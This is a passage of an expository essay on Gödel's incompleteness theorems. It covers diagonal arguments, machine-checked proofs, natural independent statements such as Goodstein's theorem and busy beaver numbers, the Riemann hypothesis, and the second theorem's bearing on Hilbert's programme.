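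Replacing True with Prov removes the contradiction, because T does not in general prove "if Prov(⌜A⌝) then A". The argument instead produces a sentence that T cannot settle. The liar argument shows that arithmetic cannot define truth, whereas Gödel's argument relies on the fact that arithmetic can define provability in a theory. Truth and provability therefore cannot be the same thing, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gödel first came to incompleteness by comparing them.

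Gödel also remarked that any "epistemological antinomy" could replace the liar paradox. Cheng lists later proofs based on several others, including Berry's paradox, which concerns "the smallest whole number that no phrase of under twenty words names". This is a paradox because the phrase itself names that number in twelve words.

Gregory Chaitin's 1974 proof belongs to this family. It uses sentences of the form "no program of at most a million symbols prints the number n". There are only finitely many programs of that length, so all but finitely many of these sentences are true. Let T be a consistent theory that contains Q and whose axioms are easy to describe. A program of perhaps a few thousand symbols can search through the proofs in T until it finds a proof of one of these sentences, and then print the number n in that sentence. If the search succeeded, T would prove that no program of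 at most a million symbols prints n, but this program would print it. Q could prove that the program prints n, so T would be inconsistent. T therefore proves none of these sentences, and none of them is about its own provability.

So incompleteness can be proved without the liar paradox, and also without Gödel numbering. Cheng mentions a proof by Andrzej Grzegorczyk for a theory that is directly about strings of symbols and so needs no code numbers. In all these proofs, the theory can describe computations of some kind, whether on numbers or on strings.

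### Lawvere's scheme

The category theorist Lawvere offered a more serious version of the claim that the proof is a trick. His 1969 paper *Diagonal Arguments and Cartesian Closed Categories* showed that the arguments of Cantor, Russell, Gödel and Tarski are all cases of a single theorem. In an interview quoted in nLab's *Lawvere's fixed point theorem*, he said that the paper had "demystified" Gödel's theorem by deriving it from "some very simple algebra".

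The idea does not require category theory. Take a square table with the same labels on its rows and columns, and let g be a rule that assigns to each possible entry a possible entry, perhaps the same one. Apply g to each diagonal entry and write the results in order as a row. If this row is already in the table, as row a, then its entry in column a is both the diagonal entry and g of the diagonal entry, so g leaves that entry unchanged. If g changes every possible entry, as swapping yes and no does, then the row cannot be in the table.

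Yanofsky presents Lawvere's argument in terms of sets and functions and works through many examples. In the four below, each entry is yes or no, and g swaps the two.

| Result | Rows | Columns | Entry | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cantor's theorem | sets of whole numbers in a list | whole numbers | is the number in the set? | no list contains every set of whole numbers |
| Russell's paradox | sets | sets | is the column's set a member of the row's set? | the sets that are not members of themselves do not form a set |
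| Turing's theorem | programs | numbers of programs | does the program halt on that number? | no program decides halting |
| Tarski's theorem | formulas about one number | codes of formulas | is the formula true of the code? | no formula of arithmetic defines truth |

The diagonal lemma uses the scheme in the other direction. The entry for a formula and a code is now the sentence we get by substituting the code into the formula, and g turns a sentence C into the sentence A(⌜C⌝). This time the new row is in the table, so some sentence C is provably equivalent to A(⌜C⌝).

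Later work supports Lawvere's view that this part of the proof is easy. *Substructural fixed-point theorems and the diagonal argument* (Roberts, 2021) shows that the argument needs even less structure than Lawvere assumed. It also quotes the geometer Mikhail Gromov, who wrote that the "childish simplicity" of the proof does not make Gödel's theorem less significant.

Yanofsky asks, without answering, whether self-reference is essential to such arguments. To differ from every row of the table, a new row only has to differ from each one somewhere, and those places do not have to be on the diagonal.

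### What the scheme leaves out

Lawvere's theorem applies only if the new row occurs in the table, which must be proved for each application. Higuchi points out that, for ordinary sets, a table whose rows include every possible function exists only if there is exactly one possible entry, which makes the result trivial. An interesting application must therefore limit which functions count, and then show that the table contains the new row. For the diagonal lemma, this means producing the formula D(x, y), which describes substituting a numeral into a formula and calculating the code of the result. Higuchi considers this step part of the application, not part of Lawvere's theorem.

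The choice of table takes some care. Yanofsky treats provably equivalent formulas as the same, but Higuchi shows that this can cause errors. Two equivalent formulas have different codes, so a statement about codes can be true of one and false of the other. The four steps above avoid this problem by working with the codes themselves.

Presburger arithmetic, the theory of addition alone, shows that a Gödel sentence requires more than coding formulas as numbers. Its formulas can be coded in the same way, a program can check its proofs, and Lawvere's theorem still holds. But the theory is complete, so it cannot have a Gödel sentence. Formulas that use only addition cannot describe substitution and provability. Formulas that also use multiplication can, because they can define the beta function, which codes finite sequences of numbers.

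Later mathematicians showed how little notation this requires. In 1961 Martin Davis, Hilary Putnam and Julia Robinson showed that no algorithm can decide, for every equation built from sums, products and variable exponents, whether it has a whole-number solution. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich showed that the same is true without variable exponents. Together they proved that for every set of whole numbers a program can list, there is a polynomial equation containing a parameter n that has a whole-number solution exactly when n is in the set. The statement that a given program halts is therefore equivalent to the statement that a particular polynomial equation has a whole-number solution.

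It follows that for every 1-consistent, effectively axiomatised theory containing Q, there is an equation that has no solutions but that the theory does not prove to have none. Otherwise one could decide whether any given equation has a solution by searching simultaneously for a solution and for a proof that there is none. Neither the equation nor the statement that it has no solutions mentions proofs, formulas or codes. A diagonal argument alone would not lead anyone to expect that such equations exist.

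The scheme also leaves out the facts about proofs needed to get from the diagonal lemma to an incompleteness theorem. T must be able to verify its own proofs, and the argument needs 1-consistency or Rosser's comparison of codes. Higuchi adds that the second theorem takes further work and does not follow from just relabelling Lawvere's argument.

### Proofs checked by computer

Natarajan Shankar proved the first theorem in 1986 using a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof. Russell O'Connor and John Harrison later produced their own versions. Paulson's *A Mechanised Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems using Nominal Isabelle* (2021) describes the first machine-checked proof of the second theorem. The formal proof covers both theorems in under 12,400 lines, and the work revealed gaps and errors in the published literature.

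Paulson's proof is about a theory of finite sets instead of numbers. A finite sequence is an object in such a theory, so he did not need the beta function. In *Mechanizing Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems and Provability Logic*, Saitou and Noguchi (2026) report what they believe are the first complete checked proofs of both theorems that stay within arithmetic. They used the proof assistant Lean 4 and finished both proofs in September 2024.

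The first theorem has a short proof once representability is established. Let T be 1-consistent and effectively axiomatised, and let D be the set of codes of formulas A(x) such that T refutes A(⌜A⌝). A program can list the members of D by searching through the proofs in T. By the representability theorem, there is then a formula R(x) such that T proves R(n) exactly when n is in D. Let r be the code of R. T proves R(r) exactly when r is in D, and r is in D exactly when T refutes R(r). Since T is consistent, it neither proves nor refutes R(r).

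Saitou and Noguchi need even less arithmetic than Q for this theorem. Their only axioms are the usual ones for equality, particular facts such as 2 + 3 = 5, 2 × 3 = 6 and 2 ≠ 3, and a statement for each n that the numbers below n are 0, 1 and so on up to n − 1.

Most of the work lies outside the self-reference. According to Saitou and Noguchi, the main obstacle, especially for the second theorem, is developing the theory of formulas and proofs inside arithmetic. They made this easier by using Gödel's completeness theorem, which let them show that a sentence holds in every structure that satisfies the axioms instead of constructing a proof of it inside the theory.

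The checked proofs rule out a hidden vicious circle in the argument. In *A Machine-Assisted Proof of Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems* (2021), Paulson calls the theorems "undoubtedly the most misunderstood results in mathematics" and hopes that a proof anyone can inspect on their own computer will help to demystify them. Such a proof can help with misunderstandings about the argument, but a proof assistant can't check whether the theorems have consequences for minds or for knowledge.

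### Cheng's account of depth

Someone could accept all of this and still think the theorem shallow. Cheng's paper on its depth proposes three criteria: influence, fruitfulness and unity.

- Influence covers the theorem's effects on logic, philosophy and computer science. Cheng describes Turing's result on the halting problem as a sharpening of Gödel's.
- Fruitfulness covers the variety of proofs, the generalisations and the research into where the theorem stops applying. One generalisation concerns theories whose axioms no algorithm can recognise but some arithmetical formula defines. Such a theory is still incomplete if it proves no false sentences up to a certain level of complexity. Lowering that level by one is enough for a complete theory to exist.
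- Unity is the way the theorem connects fields that look unrelated. For instance, a theory is essentially incomplete exactly when all its consistent, effectively axiomatised extensions in the same language are undecidable.

Cheng says at the start that he takes the theorem's depth for granted, because logicians widely judge it to be deep, and asks only what that depth consists in. He also holds that logicians are the right people to judge it, and that topologists, for example, are not. The paper therefore will not persuade a sceptic who suspects logicians of overrating their own subject.

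The criteria are more useful than the starting assumption, but influence is weak evidence, since a result can be influential because people misunderstand it. Fruitfulness and unity are stronger evidence because they rest on further theorems, which a sceptic can check. They count against the idea that Gödel merely restated the liar paradox, because a restatement would not explain why addition alone gives a complete theory and addition with multiplication does not. But they do not prove that the theorem is deep, and Cheng himself says that none of the three criteria is sufficient.

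Cheng also concedes that people might no longer consider the theorem deep if its depth depended only on the original proof and not on the research that followed. Gödel's proof is now standard material for advanced undergraduates, and the irrationality of the square root of two, which seemed deep to the ancients, may now look too simple to count as deep.

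## Whether incompleteness reaches ordinary mathematics

The sentences that Gödel and Rosser constructed fit the third deflationary claim, that only artificial sentences are independent. Since the 1970s, however, logicians have found independent sentences about sequences of numbers, colourings and trees, with no mention of proofs or codes. It is less clear whether independence affects the questions that mathematicians ask for their own reasons.

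### Goodstein's theorem

In 1944 the English logician Reuben Goodstein studied sequences of whole numbers formed by repeatedly changing the base and subtracting 1. The starting number is written as a sum of powers of 2, with the exponents written the same way, so that 35 = 2⁵ + 2 + 1 becomes 2^(2² + 1) + 2 + 1. Changing every 2 to a 3 and subtracting 1 gives the next term. Writing that term in powers of 3 the same way, changing every 3 to a 4 and subtracting 1 gives the term after it, and the base keeps rising by one at each step.

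The number 3 is 2 + 1 in base 2, so the first step changes the 2 to a 3 and subtracts 1, giving 3 + 1 − 1 = 3. In base 3 this is a single 3, which changes to 4, and subtracting 1 gives 3 again. In base 4 the number contains no 4s, so changing the base no longer has any effect and each step only subtracts 1. The sequence is 3, 3, 3, 2, 1, 0.

The sequence from 4 starts very differently. The last column of the table shows each term with ω in place of the base.

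| Term | Base | Written in that base | With ω for the base |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 2² | ω^ω |
| 26 | 3 | 2 × 3² + 2 × 3 + 2 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 2 |
| 41 | 4 | 2 × 4² + 2 × 4 + 1 | ω²·2 + ω·2 + 1 |
| 60 | 5 | 2 × 5² + 2 × 5 | ω²·2 + ω·2 |
| 83 | 6 | 2 × 6² + 6 + 5 | ω²·2 + ω + 5 |
| 109 | 7 | 2 × 7² + 7 + 4 | ω²·2 + ω + 4 |

The base rises by one at each step while the last digit falls by one. When the last digit is 0, the next step borrows from the digit before it, and the last digit starts again at one less than the base. Reaching 0 again takes about as many steps as the size of the base, so the base roughly doubles between one borrowing and the next. It doubles more than 400 million times before the sequence reaches 0, which takes 3 × 2^402,653,211 − 3 steps, a number with about 121 million digits.

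Goodstein's theorem is that every such sequence reaches 0. The proof uses the ordinals, which extend the counting numbers beyond the finite. After 0, 1, 2 and so on comes ω, then ω + 1, ω + 2, and later ω·2, ω² and ω^ω. Replacing the base with ω gives a term's ordinal, so changing the base does not affect the ordinal, but subtracting 1 lowers it. The ordinals in the last column therefore keep falling, and ordinals cannot fall for ever. Any step down from ω, for example, lands on a finite number, from which only finitely many more steps are possible.

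PA cannot carry out this argument for all starting numbers at once. In 1936 Gerhard Gentzen proved PA consistent using the principle that ordinals of this kind cannot fall forever, plus reasoning that PA can carry out. By the second theorem, PA therefore does not prove the principle. PA might still have proved Goodstein's theorem in some other way, but in 1982 Laurence Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that it does not, assuming PA is consistent. PA can prove that Goodstein's theorem implies Con(PA).

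The lengths of Goodstein sequences also show why PA cannot prove that they all reach 0. The sequences starting from 1, 2 and 3 reach 0 in 1, 3 and 5 steps, but the one starting from 4 takes a number of steps with about 121 million digits. If PA proves that a program stops on every input, there is a limit to how fast the program's running time can grow, and the lengths of Goodstein sequences outgrow every such limit.

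For each particular starting number, PA proves that the Goodstein sequence reaches 0, because a finite calculation shows it. PA cannot prove the general statement that every such sequence reaches 0. This statement is not a Π1 sentence, since no finite calculation could show that a sequence goes on forever. Its independence from PA therefore does not show that it is true. The proof that it is true uses ordinals and can be carried out in ZFC.

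### Colourings, trees and graphs

Jeff Paris and Leo Harrington had published an independent sentence of this kind in 1977. Any six people include three who all know one another or three who are all strangers. Ramsey's theorem generalises this. For any numbers e, k and m there is a number N such that, however one colours the e-member subsets of {1, …, N} with k colours, some set of at least m numbers has all its e-member subsets in one colour. PA proves Ramsey's theorem.

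Paris and Harrington added the condition that the number of members in the set must be at least as large as its smallest member. For example, {3, 8, 20} qualifies but {5, 8, 20} does not. The strengthened theorem is still true because it follows from a version of Ramsey's theorem for infinite sets. But it implies Con(PA), so PA does not prove it if PA is consistent.

The American logician Harvey Friedman looked for similar examples in theories stronger than PA. He started from Joseph Kruskal's 1960 theorem that in any infinite list of finite trees, which are branching networks without loops, some tree fits inside a later one. Friedman turned this into a statement about finite lists. If the nth tree in a list has at most n + k points and no tree fits inside a later one, then there is a limit, depending on k, to how long the list can be. Friedman showed that some theories much stronger than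 PA do not prove that such a limit exists for every k.

Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour later proved the graph minor theorem, which is like Kruskal's theorem but covers networks of every kind. With Friedman they showed that an even stronger theory cannot prove it. This is the best evidence so far against the deflationary claim, because Robertson and Seymour were trying to understand graphs, not looking for independent sentences. It does not threaten everyday practice, though. ZFC proves the graph minor theorem, and the arithmetical sentences in this family are Friedman's finite versions, not the theorem Robertson and Seymour set out to prove.

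New examples still appear. A five-line program computes the Laver function, which Richard Laver defined in 1992 while studying very large infinite sets. The function's first four values are 0, 1, 2 and 4, and the fifth is far too large for any computer to store. FrenzyMath's *A Formalization at Large* (2026) describes how mathematicians used the proof assistant Lean to check, and in places repair, Renrui Qi's proof that PA cannot show that this program stops on every input. The result assumes I3, an axiom about infinite sets that is far stronger than anything in ZFC.

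### Busy beaver numbers

Turing machines give a way to measure how simple an independent sentence can be. A machine with n states and the two symbols 0 and 1 has 2n instructions, one for each combination of state and symbol. BB(n), the nth busy beaver number, is the largest number of steps that any such machine takes before stopping when started on a blank tape, not counting machines that never stop. The first four values are 1, 6, 21 and 107.

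The fifth busy beaver value is 47,176,870. Each of the ten instructions of a five-state machine has 21 possibilities: stop, or write one of two symbols, move left or right and go to one of five states. That makes about 17 trillion machines, and proving the value requires showing that every one that runs for more than 47,176,870 steps never stops. An online collaboration showed this with programs that recognise patterns in endless runs, and checked the result in the proof assistant Rocq. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *TMBR* (2025), the collaboration's monthly report, the group took more than a year to write up the proof, and the paper came out in September 2025.

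Nobody knows the sixth value, BB(6). BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* gives a lower bound built in three stages. The first is a tower of eight 10s (10 to the power 10 to the power 10 and so on), and the value of each tower is the number of 10s in the next. Finding the exact value of BB(6) requires knowing whether a machine called Antihydra stops. Antihydra in effect starts with 8 and keeps multiplying by 1.5, rounding down, which gives 8, 12, 18, 27, 40 and so on. It stops if the count of odd numbers ever exceeds twice the count of even ones. Odd and even numbers seem to turn up about equally often, so it probably runs for ever, but nobody has proved it. The question may just be hard, and nothing yet suggests that ZFC cannot settle it.

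For larger n, ZFC fails to settle the value of BB(n). Consider a machine that searches through all proofs in ZFC and stops if it finds a proof of 0 = 1. Suppose this machine has n states and ZFC proves that BB(n) is some number b. If ZFC is consistent, the machine is still running after b steps, and this can be proved in ZFC by calculation. ZFC would then prove that the machine never stops, and so would prove Con(ZFC), which the second theorem rules out. If ZFC is also 1-consistent, it does not prove that the machine stops either.

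In 2016, Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson built the first explicit Turing machine whose halting ZFC cannot settle, with 7,910 states. BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence* lists the later records for the smallest such machine. Stefan O'Rear reached 748 states within the same month, and Andrew J. Wade reached 432 in August 2025. Four more records followed within eleven days in October 2026, the last a 215-state machine by Vladimir Reshetnikov on 21 October. The people who set the last three records used ChatGPT or Claude to help find the machines or to write computer-checked proofs about them.

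Those checks matter because the constructions are intricate. In an exchange about the 432-state record, Shawn Ligocki, who works on these machines, warned that all the results so far could contain minor bugs and that, as far as he knew, none had been formally verified. Matthew House, who also works on them, explained why the machines can search for a contradiction in a theory with fewer axioms than ZFC, which saves states. Any contradiction in ZFC translates into one in ZFC without the axioms of choice and regularity, so the two theories are either both consistent or both inconsistent.

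The smallest n for which ZFC does not settle BB(n) therefore lies between 6 and 215. Aaronson has conjectured that it is at most 20, and at most 10 for PA. The recent machines do not refute the claim that independent sentences are artificial, because whether one of them halts is just Con(ZFC) in another form. They do show that independent sentences need not be long or complicated. The original 7,910-state machine is based on a more natural statement, due to Friedman, about graphs, but he has not published a proof that it is independent of ZFC.

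### The continuum hypothesis

The continuum hypothesis is that no set of real numbers is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of all real numbers. A Π1 sentence is true if it is independent, but the independence of the continuum hypothesis does not settle whether it is true, because no calculation could exhibit a set of intermediate size.

The proofs that the continuum hypothesis is independent of the axioms of set theory don't use a Gödel sentence, as Gödel's proof of the first incompleteness theorem does. In the 1930s Gödel showed that every structure satisfying the axioms contains another, the constructible universe, where the hypothesis holds. Cohen later found a way to add enough new sets of whole numbers to a structure to make the hypothesis fail.

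Both methods leave the whole numbers unchanged, so they do not change the truth-value of any arithmetical sentence. Adding the continuum hypothesis or its negation to ZFC therefore does not settle any arithmetical sentence that ZFC leaves undecided.

Whitehead's problem, a question about infinite commutative groups, is a clear case of independence in ordinary mathematics. Algebraists asked it in the 1950s for reasons unrelated to logic, and in 1974 Saharon Shelah proved that ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, does not settle it. His proof uses methods that Gödel and Cohen developed for set theory, not the incompleteness theorems.

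Logicians disagree about whether the continuum hypothesis has an answer. Alvir, one of the logicians in Wolchover's column, thinks its current status is "very little evidence" that any mathematical problem is beyond proof altogether. Mathematicians might settle it with a new axiom, an endless scheme of axioms, or a different logic. She sees no reason why they couldn't find radically new techniques for it, as they have for other problems.

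### The Riemann hypothesis

Popular writers have often suggested that a famous unsolved problem might be one of Gödel's unprovable truths, and the Riemann hypothesis was a favourite candidate. For example, one discussion question in Scientific American's *Do you think the Riemann Hypothesis is true?* was whether the hypothesis would "forever remain beyond the reach of mathematical proof".

Bernhard Riemann proposed the hypothesis, which concerns the zeta function, in 1859. For a number s greater than 1, this function is the sum 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + …, and Riemann extended it to complex numbers. The hypothesis is that, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, the function equals zero only at complex numbers whose real part is ½. The positions of these zeros determine how regularly the primes are spread out.

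The Riemann hypothesis is a statement about complex numbers, but it is equivalent to a Π1 sentence. In 2002 Jeffrey Lagarias proved it equivalent to an inequality about divisors. For each positive integer n, let H be the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The hypothesis is true exactly when, for every n, the divisors of n add up to at most H + e^H × log H, where log is the natural logarithm. For n = 12, the divisors add up to 28 and the right-hand side is about 28.32. If the inequality failed for some n, a finite calculation would show it. In *Three announcements*, Aaronson describes a 744-state Turing machine he built with Yuri Matiyasevich and O'Rear that stops if and only if the hypothesis is false.

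A theory such as ZFC could therefore leave the Riemann hypothesis undecided, in which case the hypothesis would be true. But nobody could establish its independence while its truth remained in doubt, because a proof that ZFC does not refute it would also prove the hypothesis. The only argument for independence is that mathematicians have failed to find a proof in more than 160 years.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, written in 17 million lines of Lean code. Yates (2026), in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths*, quotes him as saying he discovered it "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model. According to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, Alpöge released no version for human readers because the written versions ran to more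 than 250,000 pages.

The next day the maintainers of Lean and its mathematical library certified the proof in the Lean community's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code. Two separate tools confirmed that the code proves the library's own statement of the hypothesis, and several independently written programs checked every step.

The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis ends the speculation that the hypothesis might be unprovable, but it does not show that the hypothesis is provable in PA or ZFC. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, found that the proof depends only on Lean's three standard axioms. Lean's logic with those axioms is stronger than ZFC and proves Con(ZFC), so a theorem of Lean is not automatically a theorem of ZFC. Number theorists can often replace strong assumptions with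 weaker ones, but they have to do this separately for each proof.

### The effect on working mathematicians

Logicians disagree about how much incompleteness matters to the rest of mathematics. Feferman found the theorems' relevance there largely unsubstantiated, and argued that all the mathematics used in science fits into a theory that proves no more about whole numbers than PA does. Raatikainen gives this view some support in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, writing that second-order arithmetic, a theory of numbers and sets of numbers that is far weaker than ZFC, is more than enough for all ordinary analysis and algebra.

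Angus Macintyre, a logician whose work is close to number theory and geometry, similarly judged in a 2011 essay that the incompleteness theorems had had little effect on those fields. To support this, he sketched how to turn Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which relies on a great deal of modern geometry, into a proof in PA. The theorem took 350 years to prove, but if the sketch can be completed, the axioms of arithmetic are enough to prove it.

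Friedman expects finite statements that need axioms beyond ZFC to turn up in one field after another, and he expects mathematicians to accept the stronger axioms once they see that concrete results depend on them. He has spent decades producing candidate statements, each meant to look more like ordinary mathematics than the last. Critics can reply that statements designed to be independent are weak evidence about the ones mathematicians come across by themselves.

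The small number of natural examples is weaker evidence for Macintyre's side than it seems, because independence is hard to detect. Cohen's method cannot show that an arithmetical sentence is independent, since it leaves arithmetic unchanged. The usual method is to show that the sentence implies Con(T), and logicians have no general method for independent sentences that don't. Mathematicians also rarely check which axioms a proof needs, so some well-known theorems could be independent of PA without anyone having noticed.

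For ZFC, however, the evidence supports Macintyre and Feferman. Logicians have not yet shown that ZFC leaves open any question about whole numbers that mathematicians had already asked for reasons unrelated to incompleteness.

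## Hilbert's programme and the second theorem

Incompleteness has changed little in number theory or geometry, but the second theorem bears directly on David Hilbert's plan to put all of mathematics on secure foundations. Hilbert proposed it in 1921, and most logicians think Gödel's 1931 paper showed that nobody could carry it out. Whether they are right depends on what Hilbert was asking for and on which sentence of arithmetic expresses consistency.

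### What Hilbert wanted

Around 1900 mathematicians found contradictions, such as Russell's paradox, in the new theory of infinite sets. The Dutch mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer responded by rejecting arguments that treat an infinite collection as a finished whole, and Hilbert's former student Hermann Weyl joined him. Hilbert wanted to keep these arguments and still answer the critics. According to Zach, in *Hilbert's Program Then and Now*, he hoped to "dispose of the foundational questions in mathematics once and for all" in two steps. Mathematicians would first express all of mathematics in theories with exact axioms and rules. They would then prove these theories consistent, using only methods that the critics accepted.

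Hilbert called such methods finitary. They concern objects that one can write down and inspect completely, such as the rows of strokes 11 and 111. Joining these in either order gives 11111, and one can check this without using an infinite set. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hilbert's Program* explains that a finitary general statement makes a claim about whichever row of strokes someone supplies. "T is consistent" has this form, because it claims that whichever finite string of symbols someone supplies, it is not a proof in T of 0 = 1. Hilbert never said exactly which methods were finitary. In William Tait's well-known account, they are the methods of primitive recursive arithmetic (PRA), a theory weaker than PA that allows induction only for properties that a calculation can check.

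A consistency proof would also have shown that infinite sets are a safe tool. Suppose a theory about infinite sets proves Fermat's Last Theorem, the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. If the theorem were false, checking a counterexample would refute it within the theory, so the theory would be inconsistent. So if a consistent theory of this kind proves a Π1 sentence, the sentence is true, and even someone who does not believe in infinite sets could rely on it.

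Hilbert also had a method for finding the consistency proofs, which Zach (2026) explains in *Hilbert's Program and Infinity*. The method replaces "there is" and "for every" with special terms. One such term stands for "the least number whose square is 49, if there is one". Its axioms include "if 7 × 7 = 49, then the square of this number is 49".

Suppose that a proof of 0 = 1 used only this term. If we replace the term with 0 throughout, the axiom becomes "if 7 × 7 = 49, then 0 × 0 = 49", which is false. We then try 1, 2, 3 and so on until we reach 7, the first number that works. All the axioms in the proof are now true statements about particular numbers, and the rules lead only from true statements to true ones, so the last line cannot be 0 = 1.

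When a proof contains several of these terms, correcting the number for one can make the number for another wrong, so one also has to show that the corrections end. In 1928 Hilbert announced that Wilhelm Ackermann and John von Neumann had shown this for number theory. But von Neumann's proof did not cover induction, and soon after Gödel's paper appeared, von Neumann found a counterexample to Ackermann's procedure.

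### Proving the second theorem from the first

Half of the first theorem is that if T is consistent, then T does not prove its Gödel sentence G. T can express this statement and, if T is strong enough, prove it. Since "T does not prove G" is equivalent in T to G, T then proves "if Con(T), then G". If T also proved Con(T), it would prove G, which the first theorem rules out if T is consistent.

The full proof needs three facts about the formula Prov. Martin Löb stated them in this form in 1955, and logicians call them the derivability conditions. Write □A for Prov(⌜A⌝), the sentence expressing that A is provable in T. For all sentences A and B:

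- D1: if T proves A, then T proves □A.
- D2: T proves "if □(if A then B) and □A, then □B".
- D3: T proves "if □A, then □□A".

D1 holds because T can check any particular proof. D2 holds because a proof of "if A then B", followed by a proof of A and then the line B, is a proof of B. D3 is the condition that T can prove D1 for itself.

Con(T) is the sentence "not □(0 = 1)", and T proves "G if and only if not □G". The argument has five steps.

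1. By the choice of G, T proves "if □G, then not G".
2. By D1, T proves □(if □G, then not G). By D2, T therefore proves "if □□G, then □(not G)".
3. By D3, T proves "if □G, then □□G". Combining this with step 2, T proves "if □G, then □(not G)".
4. Since 0 = 1 follows by logic from G and not G, D1 and D2 show that T proves "if □G and □(not G), then □(0 = 1)".
5. Steps 3 and 4 together show that T proves "if □G, then □(0 = 1)". So T proves "if Con(T), then not □G", and therefore "if Con(T), then G".

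If T proved Con(T), it would prove G, and a consistent T does not prove G. This completes the proof.

T also proves the converse, "if G, then Con(T)", because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including G. Every Gödel sentence of T is therefore equivalent in T to Con(T). Feferman was right that Gödel contrived his sentence to prove incompleteness, but it is equivalent to the consistency statement that Hilbert wanted to prove.

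D3 is the hardest to prove. T has to prove a general fact about all its own proofs, which requires induction, and Q has no induction. The first detailed proof appeared in 1939, in the second volume of Hilbert's book with Paul Bernays, and Bernays wrote most of it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, serious opposition among logicians to Gödel's conclusions then ended.

### Which sentence expresses consistency

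The proof shows that T does not prove one particular sentence, Con(T), but T may still prove another sentence that appears to express consistency.

Rosser's notion of provability, from his proof of the first theorem, is an example. It counts a proof of A only if no proof of not-A has a smaller code. If T is consistent, it never proves both a sentence and its negation, so Rosser's notion applies to exactly the sentences that T proves. But T has a proof of "not 0 = 1", with some code n, and T proves that no number up to n codes a proof of 0 = 1. Any proof of 0 = 1 would therefore have a code larger than n and would not count. So T proves that 0 = 1 is not provable in Rosser's sense.

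The five steps above show that D2 and D3 cannot both hold for Rosser's notion. The resulting "consistency" sentence also would not reassure someone who fears a contradiction, because it allows T to have a proof of 0 = 1 as long as T has a proof of 0 ≠ 1 with a smaller code.

*Uniformity of Consistency in Arithmetic and Gödel's Second Incompleteness Theorem* (Grobner, 2026) gives a cruder example. A sentence is "provable*" if T proves it and it is not the sentence 0 = 1. T easily proves that 0 = 1 is not provable*. D2 fails because T would have to prove that "1 = 2" and "if 1 = 2, then 0 = 1" are not both provable*, which amounts to proving Con(T).

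In 1960 Feferman showed that the trouble can also come from how one describes the axioms. Here a sentence is an "axiom*" if it is an axiom of PA and is consistent with all the earlier axioms in a fixed list. If PA is consistent, the axioms* are exactly the axioms of PA. But PA proves that no contradiction follows from the axioms*, because a proof uses only finitely many of them, and the last one it uses counts as an axiom* only if it and all the earlier axioms on the list are consistent together.

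Feferman also found a simple condition that excludes such descriptions. The formula picking out the axioms must have the form "some number passes this test", where a computer could carry out the test. A consistent theory that contains PA does not prove the sentence expressing its own consistency if that sentence is built from a formula of this form. The usual description of PA's axioms has this form. The description of the axioms* does not, because "these axioms are consistent" is a claim about every number.

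Unlike the first theorem, the second therefore depends on a judgement about which sentences express consistency. The judgement is not hard to make in practice, because Con(T) follows the definition of a proof clause by clause, while the provable alternatives add a condition only to exclude contradictions.

### The case that Gödel refuted Hilbert

Von Neumann concluded almost at once that Hilbert's plan had failed. Suppose that PA can reproduce all finitary reasoning. Then anyone with a finitary proof that PA is consistent could turn it into a proof of Con(PA) in PA, and by the second theorem PA would be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, no finitary proof of its consistency exists. The same argument applies to ZFC.

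The second theorem rules out a proof of Con(T) in T if T is consistent, but such a proof would not reassure anyone who doubted T. An inconsistent theory proves every sentence of its language, including the one expressing its own consistency. Given the second theorem, a proof of Con(T) in T would in fact show that T is inconsistent.

Hilbert wanted to prove a theory T consistent using a weaker theory that his critics already trusted. The second theorem rules this out because T proves everything that a weaker theory inside it proves, so if T does not prove Con(T), no part of T does either. PRA therefore cannot prove that PA is consistent, and PA cannot prove that ZFC is. Mathematicians can still prove the consistency of many theories. For example, ZFC proves Con(PA). But any such proof has to assume something that the theory in question does not prove.

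Craig Smoryński has argued that the first theorem already defeats Hilbert. In 1928 Hilbert claimed that whenever mathematics with infinite sets proves a finitary general statement, a finitary proof of it also exists. But the Gödel sentence of PRA is a finitary general statement that ZFC proves and PRA does not. The philosopher Michael Detlefsen replied that Hilbert did not need this claim. He needed only that mathematics with infinite sets never contradict finitary mathematics, which consistency guarantees. This reply answers Smoryński, although it gives up Hilbert's 1928 claim. It does not help against the second theorem, which concerns the consistency proof itself.

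### Gödel's change of view

In Wolchover's column, Goldstein says Gödel proved the programme "unrealizable". Alvir was shocked to find that Gödel wrote the opposite in his 1931 paper, where he said his result represents "no contradiction of the formalistic standpoint of Hilbert". He thought there might be finitary proofs that his theory could not reproduce. In January 1931 Bernays wrote to Gödel that von Neumann took it for granted that the theory could reproduce all finitary proofs, while Bernays, like Gödel, regarded the matter as unsettled.

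Gödel soon changed his mind. In a 1933 lecture he said that PA could reproduce every proof of the strictest constructive kind given so far, and that there was reason to expect the same of future ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that from about 1934 almost everyone agreed that PA covers the methods Hilbert's school accepted as finitary. This claim rests on experience with actual proofs, and nobody can prove it because Hilbert gave no exact definition of "finitary".

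Hilbert called the view that Gödel had refuted him "erroneous" in his 1934 introduction to the book with Bernays. He held that Gödel's result showed only that one must use the finitary standpoint "in a sharper way". Artemov (2024) quotes the introduction in *Serial Properties, Selector Proofs, and the Provability of Consistency*.

In 1958, Gödel published a new consistency proof for arithmetic based on "an extension of the finitary standpoint" (Mackereth 2024, *The Philosophical Significance of Gödel's Dialectica Translation*). It uses computable functions that take other functions as inputs. The proof does not contradict the second theorem, because it uses methods that go beyond PA. Whether it carries out Hilbert's plan depends on whether someone who doubts PA would accept those methods.

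### Gentzen's consistency proof

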